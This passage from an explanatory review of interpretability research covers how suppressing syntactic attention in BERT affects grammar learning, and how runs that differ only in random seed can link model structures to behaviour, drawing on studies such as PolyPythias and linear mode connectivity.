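| SAS suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

(Each step processes 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps come to about 13 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 13 million appears to be a slip.)

Suppressing SAS throughout training made the model worse at grammar, and the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy never clearly appeared. Suppression also raised the loss, but it seems to have harmed grammar in particular. After 300,000 steps the suppressed model had a loss of 1.76, almost exactly the baseline's loss at 100,000 steps, yet it scored 0.62 on BLiMP where the baseline had scored 0.74. The size of this gap is uncertain, since there were three runs and the lower score had a standard error of 0.05.

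Promoting SAS lowered the loss early in training but made it much higher later. At 100,000 steps, the model was no better at grammar than the baseline, so more SAS than usual brings little or no benefit. In these runs, BLiMP accuracy started to climb before UAS had levelled off, so the researchers suggested that SAS only has to reach some threshold.

### The competing strategy

Unexpectedly, the suppressed model's loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the baseline's steep fall, and for a while it was the better model. Chen and colleagues infer that it had found another useful strategy, which SAS normally competes with and holds back.

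They tried to identify the strategy by hiding one word in passages of different lengths. The suppressed model improved first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. Its attention was also less concentrated on the nearest words. It may have been using the general content of a passage, as a person might guess a missing word from an unordered list of the other words. This description is tentative because, as the team acknowledges, attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses.

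The researchers explain the competition by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. A simple pattern can reduce the loss enough to weaken the pressure to learn a better one. They argue that SAS must be simple because people can understand it, and note that intrinsic dimension drops steeply just before SAS forms. But SAS takes about 20,000 steps to appear in ordinary training, while the rival strategy takes only 6,000 when SAS is suppressed. By that measure the rival looks easier to learn, so a pattern that people find simple may not be simple for a network.

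Competition could explain the fourth condition. If SAS normally keeps the model from learning other useful patterns, a short period without it gives the model time to learn them. SAS then formed earlier and UAS jumped higher than in the baseline, so these early patterns may even have helped the model build SAS.

The team tried removing the penalty at many different points in training. When they removed it well before step 6,000, SAS formed and the model did well. When they removed it long after, the usual jump in UAS never came, but the damage was limited. Removing it during the transition, at around 6,000 steps, produced the worst models, with the highest loss and the lowest scores on BLiMP and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The general pattern was the same when the team tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so differences in the time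 left to learn SAS don't explain it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model is especially vulnerable midway through a transition, when a wrong step by the optimiser can do lasting harm. The change of objective may interrupt the new strategy before it is established, but too late for SAS to form normally. The experiment shows that the timing matters but does not explain why.

### How far the conclusions hold

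The benefit of brief suppression is small and temporary. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75 with brief suppression and 1.77 without it, and there was no significant gain on BLiMP or GLUE. The researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which biases the comparison in favor of suppression. By 300,000 steps the two losses were equal. Brief suppression seems to speed up training without improving the final model.

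This model, trained in this way for this long, did not reach its normal level of grammar without SAS. That is a safer claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which calls SAS "necessary" for grammar. The suppressed model scored 0.67 on BLiMP at 100,000 steps, well above guessing, so it could do much of what BLiMP tests without SAS. Chen and colleagues also write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities. Barez and colleagues go further in their survey and describe the effect of suppression as a delay. The GLUE results fit that description, since the suppressed model rose from 0.69 to 0.73 and nearly caught up with the baseline's 0.74. But the gap in average BLiMP score had not narrowed by 300,000 steps, which does not fit a delay.

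The regulariser may also have changed something besides SAS. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed model did pay less attention to neighbouring words, which alone could make short phrases harder to learn. A good control would penalise attention between equally close words that have no grammatical link, but the researchers report no such run. They argue that their intervention is narrowly aimed and that grammatical ability followed SAS even when they made SAS emerge at a different time, but they accept that the real cause might be a closely related structure.

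They also allow that a better architecture or better optimiser settings might remove the abrupt transitions. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) give a partial answer in *Attention Head Specialization*. They trained a smaller, 4-layer BERT on fixed collections of 1,000 to 60,000 short sequences. With too little data, the model began to overfit and SAS never emerged. Above a certain amount, SAS appeared abruptly. This happened at four learning rates covering an eightfold range, although the amount of data needed depended on the rate. They ran only two seeds per rate and kept the same optimiser, so other settings could still matter.

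Catteau and colleagues also give a different account of simplicity bias. They analysed a simplified attention model in which one word in each sequence carries a hidden signal made of several features, some stronger than others. The key quantity is α = N/D, the number of training sequences divided by the number of dimensions in each word's representation. As α increases, the attention heads begin to detect the strongest feature at one critical value, the next strongest at a higher value, and so on. These thresholds describe the best solution for a given amount of data, regardless of how the model reaches it. Networks may therefore learn simple patterns first partly because those patterns take less data to detect.

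In a limiting case, the theory links the amount of data to training time. Let C measure how steeply the loss curves downward in the direction of the strongest feature. The critical α, divided by the strength of the penalty on large weights, approaches 1/C, and so does a rescaled version of the time at which the heads specialise. A more pronounced feature therefore needs less data and appears sooner. The real BERT runs matched only part of the theory. SAS emerged abruptly as the data increased, but the four most common grammatical relations all appeared at about the same amount of data, rather than one after another as predicted.

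### Models that predict the next word

Most current language models predict the next word, so a result about BERT might not apply to them. Aoyama and Wilcox found a similar order in Pythia. UAS jumped at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. In small GPT-2 models they trained, BLiMP accuracy rose in two stages, with a pause at about the time UAS jumped. Only the second stage came after SAS appeared, which again suggests that some grammatical ability does not depend on SAS.

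They then used a similar regulariser on two-layer GPT-2 models. With λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then sank almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, it hardly rose. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. This is the closest replication of Chen and colleagues' main result, though it used very small models and did not control for attention to nearby words. But suppression also tended to make the models' word probabilities better predictors of how long people take to read each word.

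The evidence from a finished next-word model is less favourable. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun at the verb. They scored the model's preference from 0 to 1, where 1 means it continues as if the subject were the only noun and 0 means it continues as if the other noun were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still usually treated the correct noun as the subject. On this measure, redirecting the four heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random heads. A second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect.

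Timkey and Linzen suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads may be vestigial. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints. That idea is compatible with the BERT results, which concern what a model needs while it is learning. Chen and colleagues removed their penalty at many points in training, but they report no run in which they introduced it after SAS had formed. Ranadive and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on class-selective neurons and found that suppressing them late in training did little harm. The same experiment on SAS would help show whether a trained model still needs it or only needed it to learn grammar.

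Changing the training can also provide evidence against a structure's proposed role. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that the abrupt formation of induction heads gives rise to in-context learning in general. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), using a model with a billion weights. They excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed much of the training pressure to form induction heads.

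The resulting model was far worse at repeating random sequences, and the usual abrupt transition disappeared. But the model could still learn tasks whose answers cannot be copied, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

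Şahin and colleagues also ran a control that the BERT study lacks, training another model with the same number of tokens left out of the loss but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the normal model, while the model whose loss excluded copyable tokens reached only 13.3%. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens they excluded, not how many. Their main results use one seed per condition, and the altered model still developed some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these tasks don't require the abrupt transition than that they don't require induction heads at all.

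## Comparing runs that differ only in random seed

Şahin and colleagues' main results come from one training run per condition, so another random seed might have given different results. A single run is also weak evidence that a structure and a behaviour are linked, because each appears only once and much else in the model changes at about the same time. If researchers repeat the run with other seeds, they can check whether runs with more of the structure show more of the behaviour, and whether runs without the structure lack the behaviour.

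Few researchers compare runs that differ only in random seed. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of mechanisms analyse one model, often at one checkpoint. Researchers who train several models usually average over them, which treats the differences as noise. Saphra's essay gives an example that uses those differences as evidence.

### Two clusters of text classifiers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, including Saphra, give the full account of that example in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They studied 248 classifiers that all started from the same trained BERT model. For each task, the runs differed only in seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a small output layer.

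The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) and whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). Each task also had a test on unfamiliar data. For MNLI, that test included pairs like "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does.

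To compare two classifiers, the team used the loss surface. Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point on this surface, and the loss at that setting is its height. A basin is a valley in the surface. Two models A and B are linearly connected if the loss does not rise above theirs along the straight line between them, where each point is a blend of their weights, αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1. The height of any barrier on the line is the maximum over α of

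L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]

where L is the loss. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. Juneja and colleagues took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line and grouped models with low barriers between them. They measured the loss on ordinary data, so the grouping used no information about the unfamiliar tests.

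The models for each task fell into a larger and a smaller cluster. The table shows average accuracy for MNLI, F1 for QQP, and Matthews correlation for CoLA. Higher is better on all three measures.

| Task | Runs | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Unfamiliar data, larger cluster | Unfamiliar data, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
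| QQP | 100 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 48 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clearest case is MNLI, where the 12 models in the smaller cluster did almost as well as the others on ordinary data but much worse on pairs with shared words. They did better on a test for relying too heavily on grammatical phrases, so they seem to have ignored sentence structure altogether. On the pairs with shared words, even the larger cluster scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so its models still relied on shared words, though less often.

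The other tasks are weaker evidence. The QQP clusters differed more on ordinary data than on unfamiliar data, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. They may therefore reflect the models' general quality as much as their strategy. In CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model.

### Trapped models and slow ones

Saphra raised a rival explanation in The Gradient, that the runs in the weaker cluster were just slower. Juneja and colleagues checked this on QQP by repeating the clustering at three points during fine-tuning. Models near the centre of the weaker cluster moved closer to that centre, while some near the boundary crossed to the better cluster. They probably crossed because the barrier is lower there, so random variation in gradient descent's steps can carry a model over it. Slower training therefore explains some of the models in the weaker cluster, but not all of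 them.

The runs lasted only three passes through the data, so the trapped models might have escaped with much longer training. The team ran this check on QQP but not on MNLI, where the clusters correspond much better to different strategies.

### Predicting a rule from attention

If chance leads models to learn different strategies, a model's internals may show which one it learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), again including Saphra, tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They used two artificial tasks in which two rules fit all the training data.

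In one task, small networks judged strings of parentheses. A network could check either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that the parentheses were properly nested. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. The training data included no strings of this kind, so the researchers used them afterwards to find out which check each network had learned. They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each combination of settings had 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights and data order.

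In the other task, 79 language models that differed essentially only in random seed turned statements into questions. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", a model that follows sentence structure produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the right one to move.

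The researchers then looked for attention patterns on ordinary data that suggested a network had learned structure. For parentheses, they looked for attention heads that separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

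For questions, they looked for heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed sentence structure on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the models that did so had the head. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed structure, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. The head is only modestly informative, since guessing "structure" for every model would have been right 67% of the time.

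The parentheses result is harder to interpret because the networks also differed in number of layers and weight decay, and these settings affect which rule a network learns. Li and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranked a randomly chosen network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't, where chance is 0.5. A predictor using only the settings scored 0.95, and one using the heads scored 0.85. On unseen combinations of layers and weight decay, the predictor using settings fell to 0.54, while the one using heads still scored 0.73. The question task avoids this problem, and the predictor using heads scored 0.76 on it.

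### When ablation and prediction disagree

Li and colleagues also ablated the attention patterns in the parentheses networks by making every head spread its attention evenly. Some heads had attended to the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Other heads had attended to the remaining positions, and networks with those heads followed the rule more after the ablation. Yet both kinds of head were more common in networks that followed the rule, so an attention pattern can predict that a network follows a rule even when the pattern apparently works against it.

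This reversal holds only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, and about a quarter of the second kind of head switched patterns between ordinary and unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. In the question task, ablating the heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, but do not claim they are common.

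They suggest that the heads that work against the rule are either side effects of learning it or heads that malfunction on unfamiliar data. They doubt that these heads are vestigial, because weight decay tends to remove unused parts, but here it made the heads more common.

Another result looks more like a vestigial structure. Of 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, although that rule would not have passed the ordinary test. None of the networks trained with weight decay did this. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through a similar stage during training. Li and colleagues think an early shortcut survived and the networks had learned to override it only on familiar strings. If so, a vestigial structure can control what a model does on unfamiliar data even when it has no visible effect on ordinary data.

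These results are a reason not to treat ablation as the final test of an explanation. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablated the heads using ordinary data alone might have concluded that they didn't matter. Ablation shows what one trained network depends on for one set of inputs, while a correlation across runs shows whether a pattern reliably indicates what a network has learned. A reliable indicator is enough for prediction but not for editing the model, since strengthening a head that works against the nesting rule could make the network follow the rule less.

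### Why 25 BERT runs showed no correlation

Suppressing grammar-following attention (SAS) during training lowered BERT's grammar scores. But when Chen and colleagues compared the 25 finished models in the MultiBERTs collection, they found no significant correlation between SAS and either grammar scores or loss.

The paper reports R² values of −317 for grammar and −2,821 for loss. A squared correlation lies between 0 and 1, so these values don't measure the strength of a correlation. R² can also mean 1 minus the ratio of a prediction's squared errors to the squared errors from always guessing the average, which is negative when the prediction does worse than that guess. A value of −317 would then mean squared errors 318 times as large as those from guessing the average, which indicates a very bad prediction rather than a strong negative relationship.

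The correlation may be missing because every run had enough SAS. Suppose grammar improves until the SAS score reaches 0.4 and then stays level. If all 25 models score between 0.45 and 0.55, the differences between them will not predict grammar, but lowering a model's score to 0.1 will still harm its grammar. Chen and colleagues' other experiment fits this explanation, since promoting SAS beyond its usual level did not improve grammar at 100,000 steps.

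There are other possibilities. The comparison could easily miss a weak correlation, because with 25 runs only correlations of about 0.4 or stronger are statistically significant. Runs with less SAS may also make up for it by relying more on another useful strategy that competes with SAS. Or the suppression may have harmed grammar partly by discouraging attention to nearby words. Training models with several strengths of suppression would help test the first explanation, because grammar should hold steady until SAS drops below some level and then fall.

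Varying the random seed provides useful evidence only when it changes a model's structure and behaviour enough to compare the two. Li and colleagues chose tasks in which networks that performed equally well on ordinary data could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on unfamiliar data. The MultiBERTs models had no comparable split in performance.

### Choosing which runs to compare

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the main public resource for next-word models. The suite has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. At every size, accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, which is close to when induction heads form.

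The team also used a statistical model to divide each run into stages according to properties of its weights, such as their overall size. The models with 160 million weights changed stage four times, at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread between seeds of at most 1,600 steps. The timing varied much more in the largest models. Their first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after the team left out two outlying runs.

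Those two runs, out of ten at that size, had sudden spikes in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They entered the third stage early, never made the normal move to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier stages. Their weights were unusual long before their accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues couldn't reliably predict final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, too late to save much computing time. A researcher who trained only one model of this size would have had a one-in-five chance of unknowingly studying an outlier.

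Van der Wal and colleagues note that the timing of the early changes may be too consistent across seeds to show whether the changes are connected to structures such as induction heads, and that interventions may be necessary to find out.

Researchers also have to decide what the seed should change. Li and colleagues varied starting weights and data order separately and found that the two could matter about equally. In extreme cases, changing either one shifted accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. Each PolyPythias seed changes both, so comparing those runs can't separate their effects.

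Forking runs, which means continuing training from copies of one checkpoint with different seeds, takes less compute than rerunning training in full. Juneja and colleagues trained their classifiers this way. Any difference between forked runs must have arisen after the fork, but the results may depend on the starting model. The clear clusters disappeared when the team started from RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer. They also largely disappeared when the team started from BERT but trained the output layer alone before the rest of the network, which suggests that the first steps after the fork matter. Forking one run at several checkpoints could show when its strategy becomes fixed, but only full reruns can show whether the original training would usually produce the same starting point.

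Researchers with a limited budget must choose between many small runs and a few large ones. Li and colleagues' parentheses networks took about 25 hours in total on a modern graphics processor, while fine-tuning Juneja and colleagues' 100 QQP models took about 500 hours on older ones. More runs make weak correlations and rare outcomes easier to detect. With only ten runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. But small networks may not develop the structures that matter in large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and the largest comparable set they mention, ten models with 7 billion weights each, has no public checkpoints.

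Comparing more seeds does not remove confounding, because a seed changes the whole run. A structure and a behaviour may vary together because both depend on something else, such as how fast the model learns. Researchers still need to intervene on the structure to show that it causes the behaviour. Developers seldom repeat a frontier model's full training run because of the expense, so there is usually no second model to compare. Li and colleagues expect chance to matter less in larger models but not to disappear, so it is uncertain whether a structure found in a frontier model would form again if the developer retrained the model.
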